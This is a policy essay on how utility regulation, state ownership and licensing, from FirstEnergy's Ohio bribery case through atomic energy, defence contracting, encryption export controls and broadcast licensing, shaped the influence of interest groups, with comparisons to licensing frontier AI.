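A regulated company's income depends on a few officials, whose decisions can be worth a great deal of money to it. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, illegally paid for some such decisions. In 2016 its power-generation business was losing money, especially on nuclear plants. The company sought help from both the federal and state governments, then concentrated on the state from the autumn of 2018. It admitted these facts in the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021).

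Between 2017 and March 2020, FirstEnergy and its nuclear subsidiary paid more than $59 million to a non-profit group controlled by Larry Householder, a state legislator. The group didn't have to disclose its donors. The money helped Householder's allies win seats and helped him become speaker of the Ohio House in January 2019. That year the legislature passed House Bill 6, which included what Power Magazine describes as a $1.3 billion bailout for two nuclear plants. The bill also fixed part of the income of FirstEnergy's local distribution companies at its level in 2018, a year of high sales. When opponents tried to put a repeal to the voters, about $38 million went to a campaign to keep the repeal off the ballot, according to prosecutors cited by Fortune (2024).

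FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to a consulting company owned by Sam Randazzo, who soon afterwards became chair of the state's utility commission. Randazzo had represented a group of industrial electricity users whose interests often conflicted with FirstEnergy's. In November 2019 the commission under Randazzo cancelled a price review due in 2024 that FirstEnergy expected to reduce its revenue. Randazzo died while facing charges.

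The nuclear bailout alone was worth more than $20 for every dollar that went to Householder's group. Some of the company's money came from customers who would have to pay for the bailout. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO orders FirstEnergy utilities pay $250 million penalty, issue customer refunds* (2025) describes how the local companies collected a charge for modernising the grid and used customers' money to subsidise the unregulated generation business. The commission also found that the companies had failed to disclose a private agreement with an association of industrial users during a 2015 case. Unorganised households could not make their own deals the way large customers with a lawyer could.

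Householder is serving 20 years in prison, and FirstEnergy agreed to a $230 million penalty. A later settlement returned $249 million to customers, according to News 5 Cleveland. The trial of two former executives, who both deny wrongdoing, ended without a verdict in March 2026. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *FirstEnergy Corruption Case Heads Back to Trial* (2026) reported in July that prosecutors expected a retrial that autumn. Bribery on this scale is rare, but a company in FirstEnergy's position would have had nearly as much reason to seek the same favours legally, by contributing to campaigns and hiring former officials.

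### The American telephone takeover

Public ownership removes the shareholders' profit motive, at least in principle, but temporary public control may leave it in place. On 1 August 1918, during the First World War, the US government took control of the country's telephone and telegraph companies. The postmaster general, Albert Burleson, had long wanted the Post Office to own them. Private investors kept their shares, and the government's contract with American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), the largest company, protected its dividends and interest payments.

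Burleson lacked the staff to run a telephone network and relied on the companies' managers. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, became an adviser. The government introduced a charge for new connections and raised long-distance rates, so AT&T got from one federal official what it would otherwise have had to request from dozens of state commissions. Several states objected, but in June 1919 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government could set the rates. Congress returned the companies to private control at the end of July and kept the new rates in force for up to four months while the states decided what to do.

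Organised workers gained something too. Telephone operators in New England, most of them young women, had waited months for Burleson's department to deal with their pay claim. In April 1919 thousands of them went on strike, shut down most of the region's telephone service and won a pay rise within a week. The takeover lasted only a year, which is too short to show how a permanent public service would have treated either group. But it shows that owners' or managers' expertise can become more valuable when the government takes charge, because officials have nobody else to ask.

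### Farmers and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a more lasting example. Congress created it in 1933 as a federal corporation to build dams, control floods, make fertiliser and sell electricity in a poor part of the South. Private power companies fought it in Congress and the courts. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the TVA in the early 1940s and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949.

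TVA promised to work through local institutions. In farming, this meant the state agricultural colleges and their advisers, who were close to the American Farm Bureau, the lobby that had grown out of the county agent system. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its decision-making to protect itself from threats. The farm groups defended TVA politically and in exchange gained a large say in its agricultural policy. The programme favoured established farmers over poor tenants, and Black agricultural colleges had almost no part in it. The farm groups also helped keep rival federal agencies out of the area and persuaded TVA to buy less of the land around its reservoirs, although public ownership of that land had been one of its early aims.

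TVA was much more independent in the electricity business. It sold power cheaply to towns and cooperatives, and by 1939 a large private company had sold TVA most of its Tennessee operations. Selznick's findings therefore don't describe all of TVA. The farm groups had influence because TVA was new, had powerful enemies and needed allies, and an agency in a safer position could have conceded less.

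### Miners and the state as employer

Britain nationalised its coal mines on 1 January 1947. The National Union of Mineworkers had campaigned for this, and its general secretary, Ebby Edwards, joined the new National Coal Board. The miners soon got a five-day week. But ministers appointed the board, which could close pits against the union's wishes. As cheap oil replaced coal, the workforce fell by more than half between 1957 and 1970, with little resistance.

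In early 1972 the miners went on strike for higher pay. Because the state owned the mines, this was also a dispute with the government. Coal still generated most of Britain's electricity, and pickets stopped supplies from reaching the power stations. About a week after widespread power cuts began, an official inquiry recommended a rise far above the board's offer. Two years later, after oil prices had soared, another pay dispute led the government to limit most businesses to three days of electricity a week. Prime Minister Edward Heath called an election over who governed the country and lost his majority. The next government settled with the miners.

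Margaret Thatcher's government withdrew a list of pit closures in 1981, when coal stocks were too low to last through a strike. It then built up stocks at the power stations and arranged to burn more oil. When the miners struck against closures in March 1984, their leaders held no national ballot, and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strike lasted almost a year but caused no widespread power cuts, and the union ended it without an agreement. The miners had less influence than in 1974, when the state also owned the mines, because the country could now manage longer without them.

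### How far is AI like a utility?

Frontier AI resembles electricity most closely in its fixed costs. A developer pays for a training run once and can then sell the model to any number of customers, although each answer also uses some compute. Several laboratories now train similar models, and a single developer could avoid that duplication, which is the standard argument for a regulated monopoly.

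But AI doesn't yet have the monopoly that the bargain is meant to control. Around five laboratories compete at the frontier, with small gaps between their models, and a customer can usually change supplier without needing new pipes or cables. The supply of compute is more concentrated, though most of it is still divided among five companies. Geddes notes that in a growing market two or more firms may be as efficient as one, which weakens the case for shutting competitors out. An exclusive AI licence could therefore create the monopoly power that a commission would have to restrain. Jarrell's findings suggest that companies in a competitive market have the most to gain from such a licence.

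AI also changes much faster than electricity did. Price regulation worked smoothly for half a century because technology and demand changed predictably. A frontier model can lose most of its value within months, so a commission that took a year to set a price might finish after customers had moved to a newer model. Under the formula, a company that had built $100 billion of data centres would collect $8 billion in the first year at an allowed return of 8%, plus depreciation. Customers might have to pay this even if better algorithms had made half of the data centres unnecessary. Developers with huge commitments to buy compute might find that protection attractive. FirstEnergy's payments in Ohio show how valuable it can be for a company to have customers support assets that have become unprofitable.

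Foreign competition, which few electricity companies have had to face, limits an AI monopoly. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed models, so a licensed American monopolist that charged too much would lose customers to it. The monopolist would then have a strong motive to ask for a ban on foreign models, and could present this as a matter of national security. Foreign models would also weaken any group that tried to pressure the government by withholding American AI, much as stockpiles and oil weakened the miners.

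The duty to serve is the hardest part of the utility bargain to apply to AI. One kilowatt-hour is much like another, and a commission can check whether the supply is reliable, but AI models differ in quality and their developers have to refuse some requests. When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved organisations at the government's request, it did roughly the opposite of what a utility must do. A government could define a duty more easily for compute, which companies already rent by the hour, or require developers to offer each released model to all lawful customers at a published price. But a bank testing its own defences and a criminal preparing to attack it may ask a model for the same thing, so the developer or the regulator would still have to decide which customers to trust. Customers would have good reason to lobby over that decision.

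## What did state control of atomic energy and defence do to interest groups?

Electricity commissions worked largely in public, so angry customers could eventually organise and object. After the Second World War the US government took much stricter control of atomic energy. It owned the bomb material and the plants that made it, and it decided who could learn enough about them to dispute its decisions. In defence it left most factories in private hands but was often their only customer.

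### The campaign against the army's bill

The War Department drafted the first plan for peacetime control of atomic energy. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it as a bill in October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima. The bill would have put atomic research, materials and plants under a powerful commission. Military officers could have held its top posts, and scientists who shared information without permission could have gone to prison. May at first allowed only one day of hearings.

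The bill appalled many of the scientists who had built the bomb. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, records that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer thought the bill acceptable, while many researchers in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, objected. The objectors formed a federation and ran it from a small Washington office with one secretary. According to the American Physical Society, they argued for civilian control, less secrecy in science and international control of atomic weapons. Time's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that some talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown.

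The scientists soon had much larger allies. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large union federation. May gave way and held a second day of hearings. In the Senate, Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, secured a special committee on atomic energy, and its members spent much of November and December learning physics with the scientists' help. Legislators badly needed this help and could hardly get it elsewhere, which gave a small group with little money unusual leverage. The committee's bill put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge, and President Harry Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

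The scientists had help from the White House, and they got only part of what they wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of how Congress oversaw atomic energy, reports that the White House had its own reason to drop the May-Johnson bill, which would have made it hard for a president to dismiss the commissioners. The armed forces got a liaison committee that could take disputes to the president. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, last-minute changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets, which the scientists opposed.

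### What the government owned

The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ownership of all fissionable material in the country, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Anyone who already owned fissionable material lost title to it but received compensation. Nobody could transfer more than a trivial amount of mined uranium without a licence. The Act also revoked patents on inventions that were useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material.

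The rules on information went even further. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the AEC decided that publication was safe. It didn't matter who had produced the data. Physics World's review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy explains that, on one reading of the Act, a new idea about nuclear weapons was "born secret". Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Before contractors' employees could see such data, the Federal Bureau of Investigation had to report on their "character, associations, and loyalty".

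### A small circle

A group can't argue effectively about the safety of a plant if it isn't allowed to know how the plant works. Secrecy therefore left influence mainly to the Atomic Energy Commission, the companies that worked for it and one committee of Congress.

The government owned the plants but hired companies to run them. In the early years of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), Time reported that General Electric and Carbide & Carbon Chemicals held almost half, by value, of its contracts with major companies. According to the AEC's *Eleventh Semiannual Report*, atomic plants accounted for 3% of all American construction spending in one six-month period of the early 1950s. Other companies found it hard to enter the field. Physics Today's *AEC News* (1951) reported that the AEC was negotiating with four groups of firms to study private reactors and would postpone other proposals because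 its technical staff were too busy. One of the four groups included Detroit Edison, which later led the consortium behind the most disputed reactor of the decade.

In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber and handled every bill on the subject. No other committee could see the restricted data it saw. When the House and Senate passed different versions of an atomic bill, the committee's members negotiated the compromise. Stuart Symington had served 18 years on the Senate Armed Services Committee but learned how many atomic weapons the military had, and where they were, only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

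The committee and the AEC usually worked closely together because both wanted to expand atomic energy. They did quarrel, especially in the mid-1950s, when their chairmen detested each other, but few outsiders could take part. Civilian control also hadn't given the scientists the open institution they wanted. In *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan describe a furious 1948 letter from Louis Ridenour, a veteran of the campaign, who thought the AEC was too afraid of displeasing conservative congressmen and the armed forces.

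### From monopoly to licence

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build and own reactors under licence, while the government kept ownership of the fuel. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that the United States had no urgent need for the electricity, and that officials mainly feared the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead in civilian reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to build weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers.

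The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tended to put promoting nuclear power ahead of regulating it, because power companies were hesitant to invest. Reactors would cost much more than coal plants and might not make a profit for a decade. The AEC paid for research, waived fuel charges for seven years and tried not to burden the industry with rules. It was also under pressure from Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, who wanted the government to build six reactors itself and narrowly lost a vote on the plan in 1956.

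That year Detroit Edison's consortium applied for a permit to build an experimental reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert advisers reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. Before the AEC decided, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC granted a conditional permit by three votes to one and refused to show the governor of Michigan its advisers' report. Three unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, without a significant release of radiation.

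Companies also used their power to withhold investment. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, but a serious accident could cost far more. In 1957 a General Electric executive told Congress that the company would stop work on a reactor near Chicago unless the government provided more insurance. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability for one accident at the combined $560 million, although Congress could vote more for the victims. A senator had chosen the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily. The Act gave companies a valuable subsidy that would not appear in any budget unless a disaster happened.

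The same law also helped opponents of nuclear power, though hardly anyone noticed at the time. Senator Clinton Anderson, angry about the Detroit permit, attached amendments that required the AEC to publish its advisers' safety reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked the amendments but accepted them to get the insurance. Opponents later used such hearings to contest a growing number of licences.

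They also had help from inside the AEC's own programme. In 1969 two scientists at a laboratory funded by the AEC said that its radiation limits could cause thousands of extra cancers a year. Most specialists thought their estimate far too high, but people listened because of where the two worked. Two years later the AEC tried to keep disappointing tests of emergency cooling systems from the public and, for a time, from the Joint Committee. When the news came out, the AEC had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days, at which its own experts disagreed. Environmental groups also won a court ruling in 1971 that forced the AEC to take environmental law seriously.

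By 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had few defenders. Critics wanted an independent safety regulator, while President Richard Nixon and the industry hoped that a separate agency would license plants faster. Congress therefore gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most of the AEC's other work to an energy research agency. Walker and Wellock note that the new regulator was less likely to overlook a safety problem in order to promote nuclear power, although they were its official historians and may have favoured it. Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977. Utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978, but high costs and slower growth in demand contributed heavily to that, so it can't be attributed to the AEC's break-up alone.

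Licensing therefore slowly opened atomic policy to more groups than state ownership had, mainly because private applications led to public hearings, published reports and lawsuits. There were far fewer of these for weapons plants, which remained government property.

### One buyer and very few sellers

A market with a single buyer is called a monopsony. A company that makes fighter aircraft can sell them only to its own government and to foreign governments its own government approves. This should give its own government great power over the price, but an advanced weapon takes years to develop, and once the government has chosen a supplier, it may have no other company to buy from.

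According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence, the companies that deal directly with the Pentagon, has fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s. The five are the large diversified groups, and a few other companies still build ships and trucks. The number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 to three, and the number of tracked combat vehicle suppliers fell from three to one. In the 2020 financial year, only half of the $420 billion the Pentagon committed to contracts went to contracts with at least two bidders. For major weapons and equipment, the share has historically been 15–40%.

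The government encouraged this concentration. At a Pentagon dinner in 1993, the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, warned executives that shrinking budgets would not support all their companies, and the Pentagon later helped pay the costs of mergers. Fewer companies can more easily agree on what to ask for, as Olson's theory predicts. They are also harder to refuse, because the government can't let the only manufacturer of its tanks go bankrupt.

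Cost-based contracts protect companies further. Suppose the Pentagon expects a new missile to cost $1 billion to develop and agrees to pay the actual cost plus a fixed fee of $80 million. If the cost rises to $1.4 billion, the government pays $1.48 billion and the company still earns its $80 million. With a fixed price of $1.08 billion, the company would have lost $320 million. US law forbids fees set as a percentage of actual costs, because contractors would then profit directly from waste. But officials often estimate the cost of the next project from the cost of the last, so high spending on one project can still lead to a larger fee on the next. The Pentagon accepts cost-based contracts because few companies would offer a fixed price for something nobody has built before.

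### Do contracts follow political influence?

Contractors often spread work over many electoral districts, which can build support for a programme. Lockheed Martin advertised that its F-22 fighter supported 95,000 jobs in 44 states, giving most senators a reason to keep funding it. But President Barack Obama and his defence secretary were determined to end the programme, and in July 2009, after Obama threatened a veto, the Senate voted 58–40 to stop production.

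Researchers have mostly found a weak general link, or none, between defence contracts and congressional politics. Carol Goss found in 1972 that districts represented on the House armed services committee had more jobs on military bases than other districts, but not more jobs in private defence plants. James Lindsay found in *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* (1990) that ideology explained votes on nuclear weapons programmes much better than local economic benefits did. Kenneth Mayer found little evidence in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991) that the Pentagon used major contracts to reward friendly members of Congress.

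Studies of companies link political connections and donations to federal contracts. Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So (2013), in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, compared large companies before and after Republicans won the 1994 congressional elections. Those with former Republican politicians or officials on their boards gained contracts relative to those connected to Democrats. Christopher Witko (2011) found that companies that gave more to federal candidates later won more contracts. This is weaker evidence, because a company that expects government business has more reason to donate. Both studies cover federal contracts in general, so they may not apply to a fighter aircraft that only two firms can build.

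In *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (2020), Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan found that defence mergers reduced competition and led to more cost-based contracts, but did not significantly raise the cost of major weapons. They infer that the government's power as the main buyer held prices down. In its own report, the Pentagon likewise says that studies have found no strong correlation between consolidation and prices, though it is concerned about innovation and fragile supply chains. On this evidence, the large contractors' influence may show more in the government's dependence on them than in what it pays.

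### The licences that companies and campaigners undid

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until 1996 the State Department classed most of it as a munition, so American companies needed a licence to export it. In practice they could sell mass-market software abroad only with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a 40-bit key in eight days using idle computers. Intelligence agencies and the police wanted to keep the limits because strong encryption would stop them reading foreign governments' and criminals' messages.

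Software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals that faced no such export limits on encryption. A 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. Civil-liberties groups cared more about privacy and free speech. In 1995 the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, supported by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court ruled that computer code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals court panel agreed. In 1998 the foundation broke a 56-bit key, by then the usual export limit, in under three days, using a machine it had built for less than $250,000.

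Companies paid for most of the lobbying, while campaigners brought lawsuits and showed that the controls affected more than profits. By 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to relax the controls. In January 2000 the government gave in and allowed companies to export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. The courts had not yet finished with Bernstein's case, because the appeals court had withdrawn its panel's decision in order to rehear the case, so the constitutional question stayed open.

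### Uranium, code and frontier models

Almost no civilians depended on atomic power in 1946, so the government could monopolise it without taking away a service people used. More than a billion people use AI, and a government that restricted it as tightly would face opposition from businesses that had built their work around it. The large civilian market also makes AI developers more independent of government than weapons manufacturers are. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because the contract was small compared with the rest of its business.

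The atomic monopoly also worked because bomb material is scarce and very hard to make. A model's weights are a computer file that can be copied, so in this respect AI is closer to encryption, and foreign open-weight models are the equivalent of those 805 foreign products. Compute is the nearest thing to uranium, since a few companies own most of it and officials can count chips. But data centres have many ordinary uses, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. To own all advanced chips, as it once owned all plutonium, the government would have to take over much of the computing industry.

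AI resembles atomic energy most in its secrecy. The federal benchmark and release framework are both secret, so outsiders can't tell whether officials are restricting the right models, just as people in Detroit couldn't read the report on the reactor planned near them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified national-security version that the public can neither see nor measure. If that happens, the companies and officials with security clearances would have an advantage like that of the AEC's contractors and the Joint Committee.

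Grogan also argues that open-weight models could free a government from its suppliers, because no company can withdraw a model whose weights the government holds. That would set AI apart from the defence industry, but the argument assumes that open models have caught up with the best closed ones. They haven't, and the leading open model is Chinese. For the strongest American models, security agencies still depend on a few companies, much as the Pentagon depends on a few aircraft manufacturers.

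Companies and campaigners may not unite against AI licensing as they did against the encryption rules. Hardly any American software company gained from the limits on encryption, so the industry could oppose them together. A leading AI developer, however, might welcome a licence that its smaller rivals couldn't get. Campaigners could argue that strong encryption made almost everyone safer, but it would be harder to argue that about a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

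## What did broadcast licensing do to political influence?

Governments restricted atomic energy and encryption because they feared what enemies might do with them, whereas the United States licensed radio because stations interfered with one another. But whoever issued the licences also decided who could broadcast to the public.

### Too many stations

Two radio stations that use the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. In the early 1920s, according to *The Radio Act of 1927 as a Product of Progressivism* (Goodman, 2017), anyone with a transmitter could get a frequency by sending a postcard to Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary. By 1926 the country had 536 broadcasting stations and 89 frequencies for them. Six stations could share each frequency if they were far enough apart, which made room for 534, and another 425 applicants were waiting. That year a federal court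 and the attorney general both concluded that Hoover had no authority to assign frequencies. *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy* (McChesney, 1991) reports that about 200 new stations then went on the air and that few stations avoided frequencies others were using.

Congress responded with the Radio Act of February 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission to license stations. The commission had to favour applicants who served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase lawmakers borrowed from utility regulation and didn't define. The Act protected free speech on the air but banned obscene, indecent or profane language. Senator Clarence Dill, who led the bill through the Senate, called broadcasting a privilege and expected the commission to refuse renewal to stations that disregarded its rulings.

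### Who lost in 1928

In August 1928 the commission moved almost every station to a new frequency. McChesney writes that three commissioners with close ties to commercial broadcasting had drawn up the plan in unpublicised meetings with the companies and with engineers who often worked for them. The plan reserved 40 of the 90 channels for one powerful station each. The other 600 or so stations had to share the rest, often by broadcasting at different times of day.

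The commission seldom closed a station outright. Licences lasted three months, after which anyone could apply for a station's frequency. The commission usually divided the hours between the rivals and gave most of them to the one it considered more deserving. A station with only a few hours found it hard to raise money, which made it look less deserving the next time. WCAJ, a university station in Nebraska, had one-seventh of the time on a frequency it shared with WOW. According to Education by Radio (1933), an educators' bulletin, the arrangement worked well until 1930, when WOW asked for all of the time.

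The networks gained most. In 1927 NBC and CBS together had 44 affiliated stations, or 6.4% of the total. In 1931 they had 30% of stations and, once McChesney adjusts for hours on air and transmitter power, nearly 70% of American broadcasting. The number of college stations fell from about 100 in 1927 to less than half that in 1930. Non-profit stations of all kinds fell from about 200 to less than a third of that by 1933, and in 1934 they had 2% of all airtime.

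The commission argued that commercial stations would broadcast whatever listeners wanted, because their profits depended on it. It called educational, religious and labour stations "propaganda" stations, since each wanted to spread its own view. It said there weren't enough frequencies for every such group, so these groups should ask commercial stations for airtime. Educators replied that they had tried this for a decade without success.

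McChesney is a critic of commercial broadcasting, but the steep decline in college stations began before the Depression, and the commission's method of dividing hours made it worse. The Depression would still have closed some of them under any rules. The labour movement's only station, WCFL in Chicago, and WLWL, which a Catholic order ran in New York, fought constantly to keep their hours. Unions, educators and civil-liberties campaigners then asked Congress for a quarter of all channels, and the Senate refused by 42 votes to 23 in May 1934. Many listeners disliked the advertising, but each had less at stake than the networks.

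### Mistake, bargain or safeguard

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the government could have sold the frequencies. Frequencies are scarce, but so is land, and no commission decides who most deserves to own it. Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes Coase's point that prices were especially helpful because police forces, taxi firms, oil companies and broadcasters all had uses for the same frequencies. If a taxi firm would pay $1 million for a frequency and a radio station $3 million, the station would get it without officials having to judge either company's merits, and courts would stop anyone else from transmitting on it. Many people mocked the idea, and the United States held its first auction of licences only in July 1994, according to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009).

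The economist Thomas Hazlett thinks lawmakers understood the economics well, whereas Coase thought they had misunderstood it. In 1926 an Illinois court protected an established station from a newcomer on a nearby frequency because the older station had been there first. More rulings like this would have turned frequencies into private property. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) summarises Hazlett's argument that Congress passed the Radio Act to prevent that, and that the Act protected established stations from new competitors and gave politicians influence over a powerful medium.

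*The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett 1987) also explains why a government might give away something so valuable. Suppose a licence will earn its holder $100 million more than an ordinary investment would. At an auction, bidders would offer close to $100 million, leaving the winner with little to give up. If a commission awards the licence free, it can ask for concessions that cost the holder up to $100 million, such as unprofitable local programmes or less controversy. Scarcer licences are worth more, so the commission also has a reason to issue fewer than the technology allows. In the 1970s, American television sets were built to receive 82 channels, but viewers in fewer than 15% of markets could receive more than four over the air.

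Moss and Fein accept much of Hazlett's history but think lawmakers were sincere. Congressmen feared that a few owners would control what one of them called "the most potent political instrument of the future". Once the frequencies were taken, even someone with enough money to start a rival newspaper could not start a rival station. The Act also barred foreigners from holding licences, which station owners are unlikely to have asked for because it reduced the number of possible buyers for their stations.

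This is better evidence of lawmakers' intentions than of the law's effects, since two networks dominated broadcasting within four years. Congress re-enacted the 1927 law in 1934, which Hazlett (2014) treats as evidence of what it had intended. Regulators did eventually use the same powers against the networks. In 1941 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had replaced the radio commission, adopted rules that led NBC to sell one of its two networks, which became ABC.

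The Supreme Court upheld the public-interest defence in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* in 1969. A speaker on a small Pennsylvania station had attacked the journalist Fred Cook, and the FCC required the station to give Cook time to reply. The Court reasoned that if 100 people want to broadcast and only 10 frequencies exist, most of them must stay off the air whatever the government does. Those who get a licence therefore have no right to shut out everyone else. In 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers, even though many cities had only one paper. The *Red Lion* argument therefore applies when the number of frequencies is limited, but not merely because there are few owners.

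Politicians also used the right of reply for partisan purposes. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, later reported that the Democratic Party had supported Cook's work and encouraged complaints against conservative stations. The FCC abandoned its general fairness rule in 1987.

### Pressure without an order

A station that fears losing its licence may change what it broadcasts before anyone orders it to. In 1972 the *Washington Post*, whose parent company owned television stations, was investigating the Watergate scandal. On a White House tape, President Richard Nixon predicted that the *Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" and noted that it had a station licence to renew.

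About 30 Florida stations came up for licence renewal in early 1973. D'Alemberte (2002), in *A Rememberance of Courage*, recalls that challengers applied for the licences of only two, both owned by the *Post* company. The challengers were new firms with much experience in Republican politics but none in broadcasting. D'Alemberte was one of the stations' lawyers and may be partial, but the choice of targets is hard to explain without a political motive. The company's shares fell from $38 to $16 or $17 in the following months, though the whole stock market was also falling.

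The FCC renewed both licences, and the *Post* went on reporting. D'Alemberte credits the firmness of its owner, Katharine Graham, and the integrity of the FCC's chairman, who had once led the Republican Party. The case also shows a limit to Hazlett's argument about auctions, which remove this kind of leverage only if the buyer can keep the frequency permanently. The company had already paid for its licence when it bought the Miami station for $20 million in 1969, since most of a station's value lay in the licence rather than the equipment, but Nixon's allies could still threaten it.

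In September 2025, pressure from the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, led ABC to suspend Jimmy Kimmel's programme within hours. Kimmel, a comedian, had suggested on the programme that President Trump's supporters were trying to disown the man accused of killing the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. On 17 September Carr said on a podcast that companies could deal with Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way". The FCC licenses individual stations, not networks, and many ABC stations belong to other companies. One of these companies, Nexstar, needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion merger. It announced the same day that it would stop showing Kimmel, and ABC then suspended the programme.

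Carr denied threatening anyone's licence, and Nexstar said it had acted on its own judgement. There was no order for a court to overturn. ABC brought Kimmel back six days later, after a public outcry and a campaign to cancel subscriptions to services owned by ABC's parent company, Disney.

The FCC acted more formally the next year. In April 2026 it told ABC to apply early to renew the licences of the eight stations it owns, though no licence was due to expire before 2028. The order came a day after President Trump and his wife publicly called on ABC to fire Kimmel, and was the first such order to a major broadcaster in 50 years (Advanced Television (2026), *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent*). Carr said the review arose from an inquiry into Disney's diversity policies. In June he said the FCC had not made a decision and all options remained open (Shepardson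 (2026), *FCC chair says all options remain on table in ABC license review*, Reuters).

This time ABC fought in public. Patton's *ABC Calls on FCC to Dismiss Early Renewal License Review* (2026) reports that ABC asked viewers for support and that the FCC had received more than 140,000 comments in favour of the stations by late July. MediaPost's *ABC Blasts 'Extraordinary And Unprecedented' FCC License Probe* (2026) quotes ABC's argument that the review was a warning to every media company to accommodate the administration or "pay the price". ABC has lawyers and a large audience to help it resist, but the owner of a single station might think it safer to drop a controversial programme.

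### When the state owns the broadcaster

Public ownership gives a government more direct ways to influence a broadcaster, but rules about funding and appointments can limit that influence. The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) has operated since 1927 under a royal charter, which sets out its purposes and independence. Households that watch television fund the BBC through a licence fee, so it doesn't depend on an annual vote in Parliament. Under the current charter, which runs until the end of 2027, ministers choose the chair and four other members of the 14-member board, and the BBC chooses the other nine.

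Ministers still have leverage over the BBC because they set the licence fee and negotiate each new charter. In 2010 the government froze the fee for six years and made the BBC pay for the World Service, its international broadcasting arm, which the Foreign Office had funded. In 2015 it made the BBC take on the cost of free TV licences for people over 75.

The BBC came under this kind of pressure before it had a charter. During the general strike of May 1926 it was still a private company, and its licence was due to expire that December. Some ministers wanted to take it over. The government did not do so, but the BBC kept the leader of the opposition off the air. Its managing director, John Reith, wrote in his diary that ministers knew they could trust the BBC not to be really impartial.

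American public broadcasting has had less secure funding. In 1972 Clay Whitehead, a Nixon aide, advised the administration not to support long-term money for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting until it showed "a more responsible attitude" to controversial programmes. Current's *Nixon Administration Public Broadcasting Papers, Summary of 1972* records that Whitehead also proposed raising equipment grants for local stations from $11 million to $15 million, partly to keep those stations on the administration's side. In 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already promised the corporation, after President Trump accused public broadcasters of bias.

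In Italy, governing parties have traditionally had a large say in appointments at the public broadcaster, RAI. Ruben Durante and Brian Knight measured how much time news programmes gave to politicians from each side, and found that public television moved to the right after the 2001 election, when Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right coalition replaced a centre-left government. Berlusconi also owned the main private network, so he now had influence over most of Italian television.

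Durante and Knight's survey evidence showed that right-leaning viewers became more likely to watch public channels, while some left-leaning viewers switched to RAI's third channel, which remained closer to the left. This partly offset the change in what people saw. Political control over one source has less effect if people can easily reach another source they trust.

In a 2003 study, Simeon Djankov, Caralee McLiesh, Tatiana Nenova and Andrei Shleifer compared media ownership in 97 countries. On average, governments owned about 29% of the leading newspapers and 60% of the leading television stations. Countries with more state ownership tended to have less press freedom, fewer political rights and worse health and education, even after the researchers adjusted for income.

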